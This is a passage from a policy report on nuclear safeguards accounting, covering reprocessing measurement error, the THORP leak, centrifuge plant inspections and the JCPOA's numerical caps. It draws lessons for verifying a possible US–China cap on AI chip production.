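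The regulation also contains a method for tracking legal conditions on mixed material. Suppose a plant mixes 300 kg of uranium that carries a supplier's conditions with 700 kg that does not. The two can't be separated again, so in the accounts the conditions apply to 30% of the product, the waste and the losses. Two rivals could similarly divide a factory's output between capped and exempt production, but inspectors would have to verify the total output to convert the percentages into quantities.

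### One per cent of eight tonnes

Reprocessing plants dissolve spent reactor fuel in acid and separate out the plutonium. A large plant might handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. If the operator can measure that flow to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

In *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, Lyman (2005) describes a calculation that Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 1990. Miller calculated how large a theft would have to be for inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting it, with a 5% false alarm rate.

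We can work through the method for the 8,000 kg plant, treating the 80 kg as a standard deviation. To keep false alarms down to 5%, inspectors must ignore any shortfall below about 132 kg (1.645 × 80). A theft of exactly 132 kg would then trigger the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of it as to exaggerate it. For a 95% chance of detection, the theft has to be another 132 kg larger:

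Smallest reliably detectable loss = 3.29 × relative error × throughput = 3.29 × 0.01 × 8,000 ≈ 263 kg

Miller's own figure was 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities, for a plant at Rokkasho in Japan with a slightly lower throughput. Stealing one significant quantity from the plant in our example would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 6%.

The IAEA had used the same formula to set a more lenient goal for large plants. It later dropped that goal, and Lyman suggests that dropping it may have concealed how weak the accounting was. The agency's expected error for a reprocessing plant was still 1% in 2001, the figure Miller had used.

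Some plutonium is hard to measure because powder sticks to equipment, and scrap and waste can be too impure for reliable assay. At a Japanese fuel plant, the unexplained shortfall had reached about 69 kg by 1994. The operator spent $100 million to remove and clean old equipment and install new equipment, and reported in 1996 that it had cut the shortfall to below 10 kg. In 2002, Euratom reported an "unacceptable" amount of plutonium unaccounted for at Cadarache in France, and it took about two years to accept the operator's explanation. At one storage pond at Sellafield in England, high radiation and poor visibility kept inspectors from determining how much spent fuel was there, according to The Irish Times' *EU warns UK to clean up Sellafield or face fines*.

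### Three replies to Miller

Miller said better tools could change his conclusion. One was near-real-time accounting, in which the operator balances the plutonium accounts about once a week instead of once a year. In our example, about 154 kg of plutonium passes through in a week, so a 1% error is 1.5 kg. Counting that error alone, the smallest loss that can be reliably detected falls to about 5 kg. Miller found that weekly balances could detect the sudden removal of one significant quantity.

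Measuring what is inside the plant each week is difficult. Emptying and cleaning the equipment for a full inventory takes about a week, so the operator has to estimate the contents of tanks and pipes while the plant is running, which adds error. A thief could also take 150 g a week and have about 8 kg after a year, and in a running total this might look the same as the error from a badly calibrated instrument.

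Process monitoring relies less on exact weights. Inspectors track tank levels, temperatures and flows, and look for movements that do not fit the operator's account. Containment and surveillance can also help, because a reprocessing plant has thick shielding and relatively few exits. If cameras, seals and radiation detectors cover those exits, inspectors can have some confidence that nothing has left, even when they do not know exactly how much is inside.

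These replies add other evidence to the annual balance without disputing Miller's arithmetic, so the case for safeguards at large plants depends on how good that evidence is. Lyman, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists and opposed such plants unless inspectors could give very strong assurances, was unconvinced and had seen no report claiming that the system at Rokkasho could meet the 8 kg goal. The system's designers said the most important factor in their success was open cooperation between the IAEA, the state and the operator, much the same goodwill that ABACC relied on.

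### The leak at THORP

The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield had all three protections. In a joint 2001 paper, officials from its operator and Euratom described its near-real-time accounting as "fully operational". A few years later, a pipe feeding one of the tanks used for accounting cracked, and dissolved fuel leaked onto the floor of a sealed cell.

The dates and readings in the table come from Nuclear Engineering International's summary of the operator's inquiry. The percentages are the difference between the amount of nuclear material that should have arrived in the spent fuel and the amount the plant measured. The normal margin was 0.45% either way.

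| Date | Evidence | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| August 2004 | A discrepancy of 0.59% | Did not treat it as significant |
| 28 August 2004 | 50 g of uranium per litre in a sample from the cell's drainage sump | Did not pass the result to decision-makers |
| November 2004 and February 2005 | Uranium in samples from a second sump | Took no recorded action |
| 15 January 2005 | A sudden rise in liquid level and temperature | Did not discover the leak |
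| 17 March 2005 | A discrepancy of 3% | Suspected a calculation error and kept working |
| 13–14 April 2005 | Discrepancies of 3.9% and 9% | Asked for a camera inspection |
| 20 April 2005 | Liquid on camera | Confirmed the leak |

According to the operator's inquiry, the leak may have begun in July 2004, about nine months before it was discovered. Government safety inspectors said it went undetected for about eight months, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed*. About 83,000 litres of liquid escaped. The inquiry estimated that it held 19 tonnes of uranium, but *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, by Livens and Bodel, gives 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium. Lyman had earlier put the plutonium at 190 kg. Even the lower plutonium figure equals 20 significant quantities.

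Process monitoring should have caught the leak first. The plant's safety case assumed that staff would notice a leak within days. But the level gauge in the sump was faulty, and staff had grown used to its alarms. They also believed that a modern plant could not lose so much material, so they assumed the paperwork was wrong, according to the US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005).

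The accounts eventually led staff to the leak. They were slow, partly because the final figures could come more than a month after each batch of fuel. Lyman found no sign that Euratom had noticed the leak any sooner, although it aimed to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month and apparently had its own access to the plant's process data.

All the leaked liquid stayed in the steel-lined cell, and the operator recovered it. The leak does not show that someone could have stolen 160 kg unnoticed, because a thief would have had to get intensely radioactive acid out through the shielding. But nobody at THORP was trying to deceive the inspectors, whereas a thief would probably have taken less and falsified the records.

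In February 2006 the European Commission formally warned the operator of Sellafield that its accounting broke Article 79 of the Euratom Treaty, which requires operators to keep proper records. A warning is the mildest penalty the treaty allows. The decision covered only accounting and reporting procedures at Sellafield, including THORP, and did not find that anyone had lost or diverted material (European Commission, 2006). The Commission repealed the decision in August 2009.

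### Measurement error under a cap

Suppose the 8,000 kg in the earlier example were a legal limit on a plant's annual production. If an operator complied by producing exactly 8,000 kg, the inspectors' measurement, with a 1% error, would still exceed the limit about half the time. To avoid accusing an honest operator more than 5% of the time, the inspectors would have to set the alarm at about 8,132 kg. They would then have a 95% chance of detecting a violation only if actual production reached about 8,263 kg.

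Both margins grow with the permitted amount. If the parties doubled the cap to 16,000 kg, the smallest excess that inspectors could reliably detect would also double, to about 526 kg. As with the enrichment plant at Resende, this increase would matter most if some fixed quantity of the product were dangerous.

If their measurement errors are random, inspectors can detect a smaller annual excess by watching for longer. Over ten years, they can reliably detect a steady excess of about 83 kg a year. But if a scale reads 1% low every year, 800 kg goes unrecorded over the decade.

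A chip cap would have the same problem if inspectors estimated a factory's output from its use of electricity or chemicals. They could avoid much of it by counting numbered wafers, as long as the operator left none out of the count.

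## Centrifuge enrichment plants: detecting production above the declared amount

The operator of a uranium enrichment plant could secretly make extra reactor fuel that is physically identical to the fuel it declares. This is the closest nuclear counterpart to a chip factory exceeding its quota. For more than 20 years, the standard inspection routine for these plants included no specific method for detecting this extra production.

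### Separative work

A single centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly, so operators pipe many together in a *cascade*, in which each stage passes its output to the next. The plant takes in natural uranium as uranium hexafluoride gas and produces enriched uranium and depleted waste. All three travel in large steel cylinders.

The industry measures a plant's capacity in separative work units (SWU). As ANS's *Urenco USA milestones* article explains, the number of units a job takes depends on the concentration of uranium-235 in the feed, the product and the waste:

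SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are their uranium-235 fractions. If the waste contains 0.34% uranium-235, making 1 kg of reactor fuel at 5% takes 12.6 kg of natural uranium and 6.7 SWU. Making 1 kg at 90%, which is suitable for a bomb, takes 242 kg of natural uranium and 183 SWU.

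Uranium enriched to 5% has already had about three-quarters of the work needed for a bomb. An operator could make the same kilogram of 90% uranium from 20.8 kg of 5% fuel, leaving natural uranium as waste. Making the fuel would take 140 SWU, and enriching it to 90% would take only 43 more. The same centrifuges can do that last step if the operator rearranges the pipes or feeds the product through again.

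Analysts often judge a weapons programme by its enrichment capacity. IPFM's *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) reports an estimate by the research group VERTIC that the country can perform 90,900 SWU a year, enough to produce about 375 kg of weapon-grade uranium. Urenco's commercial plant in New Mexico has more than 50 times that estimated capacity.

### The Hexapartite Safeguards Project

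Centrifuge owners wanted to keep their machines secret, as Brazil later did at Resende, but inspectors needed to see how the pipes ran. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) uses British, American and German government documents to show that disputes, particularly over access, delayed a standard approach to safeguarding these plants for more than a decade.

In November 1980 six governments with centrifuge technology began talks with the IAEA and Euratom. The six were the United States, Japan, Australia and the three Urenco partners (Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands). The Urenco partners struggled to agree even among themselves. By late 1981 Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would make a separate deal with the inspectors for the plant at Almelo.

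The project reached agreement in March 1983. According to the Belfer Center's *The Past, Present, and Future Development of International Safeguards*, the participants settled access to the cascade halls largely by political compromise. All six governments were on the same side in the Cold War, whereas a US–China negotiation would be between rivals and would start from a much worse position.

Under the agreed approach, operators had to let inspectors into the cascade halls within two hours, whether the visit was routine or unannounced. For plants of up to about 1 million SWU a year, the participants expected 4 to 12 visits a year inside the halls and 12 to 15 outside them. *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel, 1984) presents this "limited-frequency unannounced access" as the best way to make safeguards credible while protecting sensitive information.

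Inside the halls, inspectors look for new valves, altered pipework and extra places to draw off gas. *Gamma techniques for IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) safeguards* reports that the project also recommended a *go/no-go* measurement, which shows whether the gas is within the permitted enrichment range without giving a precise figure. Inspectors could therefore check that the plant was keeping to the range without learning much about how well the centrifuges worked.

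Surprise made a small number of visits more useful. If the operator knew the date, it could make highly enriched uranium for a few weeks and put the pipes back before inspectors arrived. With only two hours' warning, it would be much less likely to remove the evidence in time. And although inspectors might come only four times a year, they could arrive on any day that it cheated.

### Three ways to cheat

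The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* lists three kinds of cheating that inspectors try to detect:

- **Diversion:** the operator removes uranium that it has declared.
- **Over-enrichment:** the operator enriches uranium above the declared maximum, especially to 20% or more.
- **Excess production:** the operator brings in undeclared feed, enriches it to the normal level and removes the undeclared product.

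Any uranium enriched above the plant's declared maximum is a violation. Excess production, by contrast, is hidden within lawful output, and because it is unrecorded, it does not show up in the material balance.

The Hexapartite approach covered diversion and over-enrichment but not undeclared feed. Governments disagreed throughout the 1970s about whether the IAEA should look for undeclared material. *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) reports that the IAEA first addressed the timely detection of excess production "in earnest" at a meeting in April 2005. At the time, inspectors visited enrichment plants as many as 17 to 21 times a year but could not detect excess production.

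The main fear was that a state would send the extra uranium to a secret plant and finish enriching it there for a bomb. The secret plant could be small because three-quarters of the work would already be done. *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Inspection Frequency and Remote Monitoring Issues* (Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues, 2010) describes such a scheme and notes that the operator might even hide the second cascade in the same facility.

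Unlike a production cap, the declared amount is not a legal limit, so an operator that wants to make more fuel can declare more. Inspectors have to establish only that actual production matches the declaration.

### What an idle fifth could make

Suppose a plant can perform 1 million SWU a year. Working at full capacity with natural uranium, it could produce about 149 tonnes of 5% uranium. The operator declares a capacity of only 800,000 SWU and an output of 119 tonnes. The hidden 200,000 SWU could produce either of the following in a year:

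| Undeclared product | Amount | Uranium-235 | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel at 5% | 30 tonnes | 1,490 kg | 20 |
| Weapon-grade uranium at 90% | 1.1 tonnes | 980 kg | 39 |

At some plants the IAEA compares the separative work implied by the declared flows with the capacity in the plant's design. If the operator declared the full capacity of 1 million SWU but only 119 tonnes of product, the comparison would show a large gap. That would not prove cheating, because some centrifuges might be broken or idle.

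The operator could also say that it had extracted more uranium-235 from each kilogram of feed, which takes more work. If it left about 0.22% uranium-235 in the waste instead of 0.34%, making the declared 119 tonnes would use the plant's entire capacity. Inspectors can test this explanation by sampling the waste cylinders. If they find 0.34%, the operator has to account for the spare capacity another way. A chip factory could similarly claim that its scanners had spent the missing hours on more passes per wafer, and inspectors would need an equivalent of the waste cylinder to check it.

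The comparison works only if inspectors know the true capacity. So they examine the design and the finished plant, and check that nobody has modified the equipment that limits the production rate. The 2015 Iran deal went further and capped the number of centrifuges.

Estimates from outside a plant are much less precise. Zhang (2026) estimates the capacity of each of three new Chinese enrichment plants at 1.5 to 2 million SWU a year, based partly on satellite images. The combined uncertainty is 1.5 million SWU a year, more than the capacity of the plant in our example. A rival that relied on such estimates to enforce a cap could not rule out production far above it.

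### Swipe samples and enrichment monitors

Inspectors now have several tools besides the original hall visits, and the table shows what each can detect.

| Tool | Diversion | Over-enrichment | Excess production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swipe samples | No | Yes | No |
| Online enrichment monitors | Partly, by checking the uranium-235 content | Yes | No |
| Load cells | Yes | No | Yes, if they cover every feed and withdrawal point |
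| Cylinder tracking | Yes | No | Yes, if all the uranium moves in tracked cylinders |
| Advance declarations | Only when inspectors check them | Only when inspectors check them | Only when inspectors check them |
| Short-notice random inspections | Yes | Yes, if inspectors enter the cascade halls | Yes |

The IAEA has taken swipe samples at enrichment plants since 1996. Small leaks leave uranium particles on surfaces, and each particle keeps the enrichment of the gas it came from. In a plant licensed for 5%, no permitted process would produce a particle at 60%, so even one such particle needs an explanation, however little uranium the operator made. It doesn't prove that the plant exceeded its limit, because second-hand equipment could have carried the particle in from another plant.

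Inspectors expect to find particles enriched to 5%. The plant in our example would leave the same kind of particles whether it made 119 tonnes or 149. Counting them wouldn't help much either, because the number on a surface depends on leaks and cleaning as well as production.

Inspectors also have trouble telling when the uranium was made. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), which lists areas where the agency wants outside help, includes dating the uranium and plutonium in environmental samples among its 17 top priorities. Better dating could show that a plant was producing after it had supposedly stopped, but it would not show how much the plant made while production was lawful.

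Researchers have looked for a longer-lasting record in the equipment, because radiation from uranium gas slowly damages nearby materials. *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (2021) explores whether this damage in PTFE, a plastic, could help reconstruct past enrichment. The doses in most common structural materials are extremely small, even when the gas is enriched to 90%, and no forensic method for verifying past enrichment had been established at the time.

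Online enrichment monitors measure the enrichment of uranium gas as it flows through a plant's pipes. The IAEA installed the first of the current type at Natanz in Iran in 2016. If highly enriched uranium began to flow through a monitored pipe, the reading would rise. But if the operator fed in extra natural uranium and drew off extra product at 5%, the reading would stay at 5%. To calculate how much enriched uranium the plant had produced, inspectors would also need to know how much gas had passed through the pipe.

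### Counting the cylinders

Excess production is easier to detect at the points where cylinders connect to the plant. With the cylinder sizes in the 2010 study by Boyer and colleagues, producing the 30 undeclared tonnes in our example would take about 46 cylinders of feed, 21 of product and 43 of waste. An operator would have to hide the movement of about 110 large steel containers a year, with each feed cylinder holding around eight tonnes of uranium.

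Load cells under the cylinders at these connection points weigh each feed cylinder as it empties and each product or waste cylinder as it fills. If a load cell records a cylinder filling when the operator has declared that station idle, inspectors have evidence of excess production. If a cylinder later weighs less than it did when it came off the station, someone may have diverted part of its contents.

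Inspectors must also know that the cylinder on the load cell is the one in the operator's records. Automatically read tags, such as radio-frequency labels, make it harder to swap cylinders or use the same identity twice. Boyer and colleagues concluded in 2010 that counting every cylinder into and out of the process would cover excess production, while enrichment monitors would cover over-enrichment.

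The count could still miss uranium that entered or left through another opening. Cameras at the connection points might show unusual maintenance work, which could be a sign that an operator was bypassing the normal equipment. The IAEA had begun using cameras in these areas by 2015, according to a report from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL 2015).

### Declarations in a locked mailbox

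The "mailbox" system is meant to prevent an operator from waiting until it hears about an inspection and then adjusting its declaration to match what inspectors are likely to find. The operator enters its records on a tamper-resistant computer as it works and cannot change them afterwards. For each cylinder, it records the identification number, the station, the weights, the enrichment, and the times of connection and disconnection.

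The operator also keeps cylinders on site for an agreed period so that inspectors can measure them. Inspectors arrive at random with little notice, open the mailbox and compare its entries with what they find. Cameras can start recording when the inspectors announce themselves, in case staff disconnect an undeclared cylinder before the inspectors reach it.

More frequent inspections shorten the time that operators must hold cylinders. Boyer and colleagues calculated in 2006 that operators of a 1 million SWU plant would have to hold cylinders for 32 days with six inspections a year, and for 11 days with 18. They thought 10 to 14 inspections a year would suit both sides.

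They also calculated how often inspectors would need to visit to catch an operator that had hidden a fifth of its capacity, as in our example. The hidden fifth produces 4.08 kg of uranium-235 a day at 5% enrichment, so it takes 19 days to make the 75 kg in one significant quantity. The operator stops cheating during the two-week annual stocktaking, which leaves 351 days on which it might do so. If an undeclared cylinder is connected on 19 of those days, the chance that at least one of *r* random inspections finds it is:

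Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − 19/351)^r

With 13 inspections, the chance of detection is just over 50%, which was the IAEA's goal. If the operator used only a tenth of its capacity to cheat, it would need 37 days, so seven inspections would be enough to meet that goal. If it switched the entire plant to undeclared production, it could finish in four days, and 13 inspections would have only about a 14% chance of catching it. Boyer and colleagues considered this unlikely, and the operator would have to explain the missing declared output.

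The same method could be more effective under a cap if the parties tolerated a small excess. Suppose they worried only about undeclared production above 5% of the plant's full annual output. The operator would need about 92 days to produce that much at the original rate, and 13 random inspections would then have a 98% chance of detecting it. This assumes that inspectors always recognise an undeclared cylinder when they see one.

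The mailbox rule requires the operator to make an entry for every cylinder it connects. Random inspections can therefore detect a violation even if the uranium in an unlogged cylinder is ordinary reactor fuel. Negotiators could write a similar rule for chips, requiring the operator to log every wafer before it enters a scanner.

### Larger plants and newer instruments

Enrichment plants are now larger than the ones the Hexapartite negotiators had in mind. The plant at Almelo had a capacity of 5.1 million SWU a year in 2025, and Urenco plans to reach about 6.6 million by 2030, according to IPFM.

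The IAEA expects a typical error of 0.2% in an enrichment plant's material balance, compared with 1% at a reprocessing plant. For uranium-235, that 0.2% is about a fifth of a significant quantity at a plant with a capacity of 500,000 SWU a year, but 3.2 significant quantities at a plant with a capacity of 9 million.

Large plants can also over-enrich uranium quickly. Once the pipes are in place, the plant in our example could make a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium from natural uranium in about two days. Boyer and colleagues judged in 2010 that unannounced inspections could detect this only if it took the operator 20 to 30 days. For large plants they recommended instruments that run continuously without an inspector present. A simulation study, *Timely Verification at Large-Scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (2017), also favoured such instruments but warned that they would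 need very low false-alarm rates. A false alarm could lead one rival state to wrongly accuse another of cheating.

Continuous monitoring depends on instruments that can fail. If all of them failed for a week at a plant of 9 million SWU, 96 cylinders would move unobserved, compared with eight at a plant of 500,000 SWU. Operators may also object to sending out data that reveals how their plant performs. One proposal is to send the IAEA only a daily status signal, green for normal operation and red for a serious loss of data. This would protect commercial secrets, but inspectors in Vienna could not check for themselves that the instruments had worked.

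The IAEA has been adjusting its inspections to these risks. By June 2025, it had applied a revised planning method to 45 states. In this method, analysts estimate how long a state would need to misuse each declared plant, then set higher detection goals for quick routes to a bomb, including the misuse of enrichment plants, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

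Existing enrichment monitors lose accuracy as uranium builds up inside the pipes, because the deposits give off the same signal as the gas. PNNL's *Next-Generation Monitor Combats Nuclear Threats* (2026) describes a prototype that uses detectors with two different shields to measure the gas and the deposits separately. In January 2026 the laboratory was preparing to test it for several months at a centre in Britain. The prototype should make over-enrichment easier to detect, but like the older monitors, it does not measure how much uranium the plant has made.

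To detect production above the declared amount, inspectors would need a flow meter that works from outside the pipe. They could then multiply the flow by the enrichment and add up the result over a year. Boyer and colleagues wrote in 2010 that such a meter had been an elusive goal for years. In January 2026 the IAEA was still asking for help to develop one, although it did not include the meter among its 17 top priorities.

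## The 2015 Iran deal: numerical caps verified by the IAEA

At an ordinary enrichment plant, inspectors compare production with what the operator has declared. From January 2016, inspectors in Iran also compared it with fixed limits. Iran had accepted these limits in return for sanctions relief in the July 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), an agreement with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

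Iran's promise under the NPT not to make nuclear weapons stayed in force. The JCPOA added numerical limits on how much enriched uranium Iran could hold and how many centrifuges it could run.

### The limits

The main limits are in EEAS's *Annex I*, the deal's nuclear annex, which the European Union's diplomatic service published.

| What the deal limited | Permitted amount | Duration |
|---|---|---|
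| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at up to 3.67%, or the equivalent in other forms | 15 years |
| Enrichment level | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz | 5,060 first-generation machines | 10 years |
| Centrifuges at Fordow, which could not enrich uranium | 1,044 first-generation machines | 15 years |
| Heavy water | 130 tonnes, falling to 90 once a redesigned reactor was running | 15 years |
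| Uranium enrichment outside Natanz | None | 15 years |
| Highly enriched uranium | None | 15 years |

The 300 kg of hexafluoride contains 202.8 kg of uranium, according to IAEA figures in The Express Tribune. The newspaper also reports a US statement that the deal cut Iran's stock by 98%, from enough for about ten weapons to not enough for one. Enriched to 3.67%, the permitted stock held about 7.4 kg of uranium-235, compared with 25 kg in a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium.

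The bans in the last two rows of the table made the caps easier to check. Iran could enrich uranium only at Natanz, so a single centrifuge enriching uranium anywhere else would have been a violation, even if the total was far below 5,060.

### Setting a cap by breakout time

*Breakout* means quickly exceeding an agreement's limits, openly or in secret, using capacity the agreement allowed. For Iran, breakout time meant how long it would need to make enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. The Obama administration estimated that without the deal this would take two to three months, and wanted the limits to extend it to at least a year.

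We can roughly check how the limits lead to that figure. If each first-generation centrifuge performs 0.9 SWU a year, 5,060 of them perform about 4,550. One significant quantity is 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. Making it entirely from natural uranium, at 183 SWU per kilogram, would take about 5,100 SWU, or 13 months of work by those centrifuges.

Iran could save time by starting with its permitted stock of 202.8 kg, which is already partly enriched. That stock would yield 6.7 kg of weapon-grade uranium with about 350 SWU of enrichment work. Making the other 21.1 kg from natural uranium would take about 3,860 SWU.

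Breakout time = (350 + 3,860) ÷ 4,550 ≈ 0.93 years, or 11 months

Rearranging the pipes would add some time, which brings the total to about a year. The table shows how the answer changes with a different stock or number of machines.

| Enriched uranium at the start | Centrifuges | Time to one significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,060 | 13 months |
| 203 kg at 3.67% (the permitted stock) | 5,060 | 11 months |
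| 203 kg at 3.67% | 10,120 | 5½ months |
| 840 kg at 3.67% | 5,060 | Just under 4 months |
| 49 kg at 60% | 5,060 | 5 days |

A cap on centrifuges alone would therefore have achieved little. With a large enough stock of enriched uranium, or a small one enriched to 60%, the permitted centrifuges could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb well within a year. Negotiators could have allowed more centrifuges in exchange for a smaller stock, but only up to a point, because 10,120 centrifuges would need less than seven months even with no enriched stock.

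Breakout time also depends on how much separative work each centrifuge does. At 1 SWU a year instead of 0.9, breakout would take ten months. The parties therefore needed an agreed figure for each type of machine, and IRNA's *Iran publishes Joint Commission of the JCPOA resolutions* (2016) lists a procedure for assigning separative work to three types.

Heavy water lets a reactor run on natural uranium, and such a reactor can be a good source of plutonium for weapons. The parties set the heavy water limit at 130 tonnes, an estimate of what Iran needed for its reactors, medical research and other civil uses.

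Negotiators could base a chip cap on breakout time or on civil needs. To calculate a breakout time, they would first have to agree on how many chips would be dangerous. If they used civil needs, each side would have a reason to exaggerate its own.

### Counting rotors and tracking raw uranium

The breakout calculation assumes that Iran has no undeclared centrifuges or uranium. A secret plant making one significant quantity a year from natural uranium would need about 5,600 first-generation centrifuges and 6.7 tonnes of uranium. Under the JCPOA, inspectors monitored the supply of both, so they had a chance of detecting such a plant without knowing its location.

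Monitoring started with two centrifuge parts, the *rotor tube*, the cylinder that spins, and the *bellows*, a flexible joint in the rotor. Iran had to give the IAEA a list of all its tubes and bellows and report every change. For 20 years, inspectors could count and number them, including those inside finished centrifuges. Iran also had to declare the machines that shape the tubes, and inspectors could monitor those machines continuously.

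Iran moved its surplus centrifuges and much of their pipework into a hall at Natanz, where the IAEA could monitor them for 15 years. Iran could take a machine out only to replace a failed or damaged one of the same type, and only after the IAEA confirmed the failure. If the stock of spare first-generation machines fell to 500, Iran could build more, but only as fast as the working ones broke down.

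The third measure covered uranium ore concentrate, the raw material that uranium mills produce. For 25 years, inspectors could check that all of it went to a declared conversion plant, whether Iran had made it or bought it. This monitoring started at an earlier stage than the accounts at Resende, which began with uranium pure enough to enrich.

The monitoring was meant to outlast the caps. The limit of 5,060 centrifuges would expire after ten years, but inspectors would keep counting centrifuge rotors for another ten. If the parties had later agreed on a new limit, inspectors would have had an unbroken count to start from.

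None of these measures depends on a ban. Inspectors could number the critical parts of lithography scanners and track them from factory to factory in the same way. The weak point is the initial inventory, which Iran supplied itself and could have left incomplete.

For that reason, the deal also gave inspectors a way to get access to undeclared sites. If the IAEA suspected a site and could not resolve the matter with Iran within 14 days, it went to the Joint Commission, whose eight members were Iran, the six other states and the European Union. The commission had seven days to advise on a solution, and Iran then had three days to carry it out. If the members did not reach consensus, five votes were enough, so the four Western governments and the EU could together outvote Iran, Russia and China.

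### A tenth of a tonne too much

The IAEA found that Iran had 130.9 tonnes of heavy water in February 2016, a month after the limits took effect, and 130.1 tonnes in November 2016. It found 131.5 tonnes in November 2019, when Iran was already openly abandoning parts of the deal.

The 2016 excesses had almost no military value. The redesigned reactor at Arak was to hold 60 to 70 tonnes of heavy water, so even 0.9 tonnes was less than 2% of what it needed. To detect an excess of 0.1 tonnes, inspectors would have to measure the whole stock to better than one part in a thousand. With an error of 0.5%, they could not have told whether 130.1 tonnes was over the 130-tonne limit.

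The governments also disagreed about whether 130 tonnes was a limit at all. For uranium, the negotiators wrote that Iran would keep "no more than 300 kg". For heavy water, they wrote that Iran's needs "are estimated to be 130 metric tonnes" and that it would make any excess available for export. Iran argued that the figure was an estimate and that it only had to offer the surplus for sale. On that reading, Iran could lawfully hold 140 tonnes while it looked for a buyer.

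There is also good evidence for the stricter reading. On 14 January 2016, the Joint Commission (2016) approved a plan under which Iran would send everything above 130 tonnes abroad before the deal took effect. The surplus would stay there, under IAEA verification, until it was sold. The commission called its decision a common understanding of what the JCPOA required. But the instruction to send the surplus abroad covered only the period before the deal took effect, so Iran could still argue that it did not apply afterwards.

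Whether 130.1 tonnes of heavy water was a violation depended on what the parties had agreed. Inspectors could establish only how much there was, so more accurate measurements would not have settled this argument.

The overshoots did not end the deal. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) notes that until July 2019, official reports and statements from the IAEA, the UN, the EU and the remaining governments indicated that Iran had met its commitments. The Joint Commission did not rule on compliance, so each government judged compliance for itself. Governments that wanted the deal to survive could overlook an excess of a tenth of a tonne. Two rivals under a chip cap might be less forgiving, especially if one was looking for a reason to leave.

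### Uranium stuck in the equipment

Some enriched uranium, called *hold-up*, stays behind in a plant's pipes and tanks. Even 10 kg of hold-up would take up about 5% of the 202.8 kg cap. Iran could not easily export or dilute that uranium while it was stuck in the equipment.

In January 2017, the Joint Commission (2017) set a rule for one plant that turned enriched uranium into oxide powder for fuel. Iran would feed depleted uranium through the equipment until the output was no more enriched than natural uranium. Once the IAEA had verified this, the commission would treat the uranium still in the equipment as unrecoverable and leave it out of the total. During the cleaning, for up to 120 days, the total would also exclude the uranium in the equipment and the material flushed out of it.

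As a condition of the exemption, Iran was barred for 15 years from building or operating any facility able to recover the uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comment on New Joint Commission Decision to Address Iran's Hold Up Material* pointed out that this wording implied the mixing might be incomplete and reversible. The criticism seems fair, since a ban on recovery would be unnecessary if recovery were impossible. The commission was relying partly on Iran's promise, though inspectors could look for a forbidden recovery plant.

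Similarly, Russian-made fuel assemblies for Russian-supplied reactors did not count towards the 300 kg limit, nor did other foreign-made fuel that met international standards. Fuel made in Iran was exempt only if experts agreed that Iran could not readily turn it back into hexafluoride. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, objected that Iran could still extract the uranium from fuel rods, so it would have more than 300 kg available for a breakout. It also predicted that Iran would exceed the limit while building up enough hexafluoride to export, but according to the official record, Iran stayed within the limits until mid-2019.

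Under a different rule for research, Iran could test some advanced centrifuges with uranium but could not accumulate the enriched product. For two types, it had to weld the pipes so that the enriched and depleted streams flowed back together. The centrifuges worked normally, but the plant ended up with the same natural uranium it had started with.

The commission at first restricted access to its decisions. RFE/RL's *Iran, World Powers Release Restricted Nuclear Documents* (2016) reports that the parties released several in December 2016 to dispel suspicions that Iran was cheating. One issue was more than 100 kg of waste containing low-enriched uranium. The exemptions may have had good technical reasons, but outsiders could easily see secret exemptions from a cap as permission to exceed it.

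Negotiators of a chip cap should settle at least these points before they sign:

- **The status of the number:** whether it is a firm limit or an estimate, and how large a measured excess amounts to a violation.
- **When an item counts:** whether the total includes half-finished wafers, scrap and chips awaiting export.
- **Exemptions:** what the owner must do to an item before it stops counting, and whether anyone could reverse that step.
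- **Conversion:** how much each type of machine or chip adds to the total.
- **New cases:** who decides them, how quickly, and whether they publish the decision.

### How inspectors lost the record

In May 2018, President Trump announced that the United States would leave the deal and reimpose sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for another year, then began abandoning its commitments in stages on 8 May 2019. By July, the IAEA was reporting that Iran had exceeded some of the limits.

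Under the deal, only Iran had to accept caps and inspections of its nuclear programme. The other governments had mainly promised to lift sanctions, so when the United States broke that promise, Iran had no inspectors to withdraw from American plants. It retaliated by exceeding the limits and restricting the IAEA. A US–China cap would be reciprocal, and a government that shut out foreign inspectors would expect to lose access to the other side's factories. That might make it more cautious about doing so, but this was never tested under the JCPOA. Iran had also separately promised not to make nuclear weapons, so the IAEA still had a mandate to inspect after Iran abandoned the caps. A chip cap would have no underlying ban to give inspectors a mandate if a government abandoned it.

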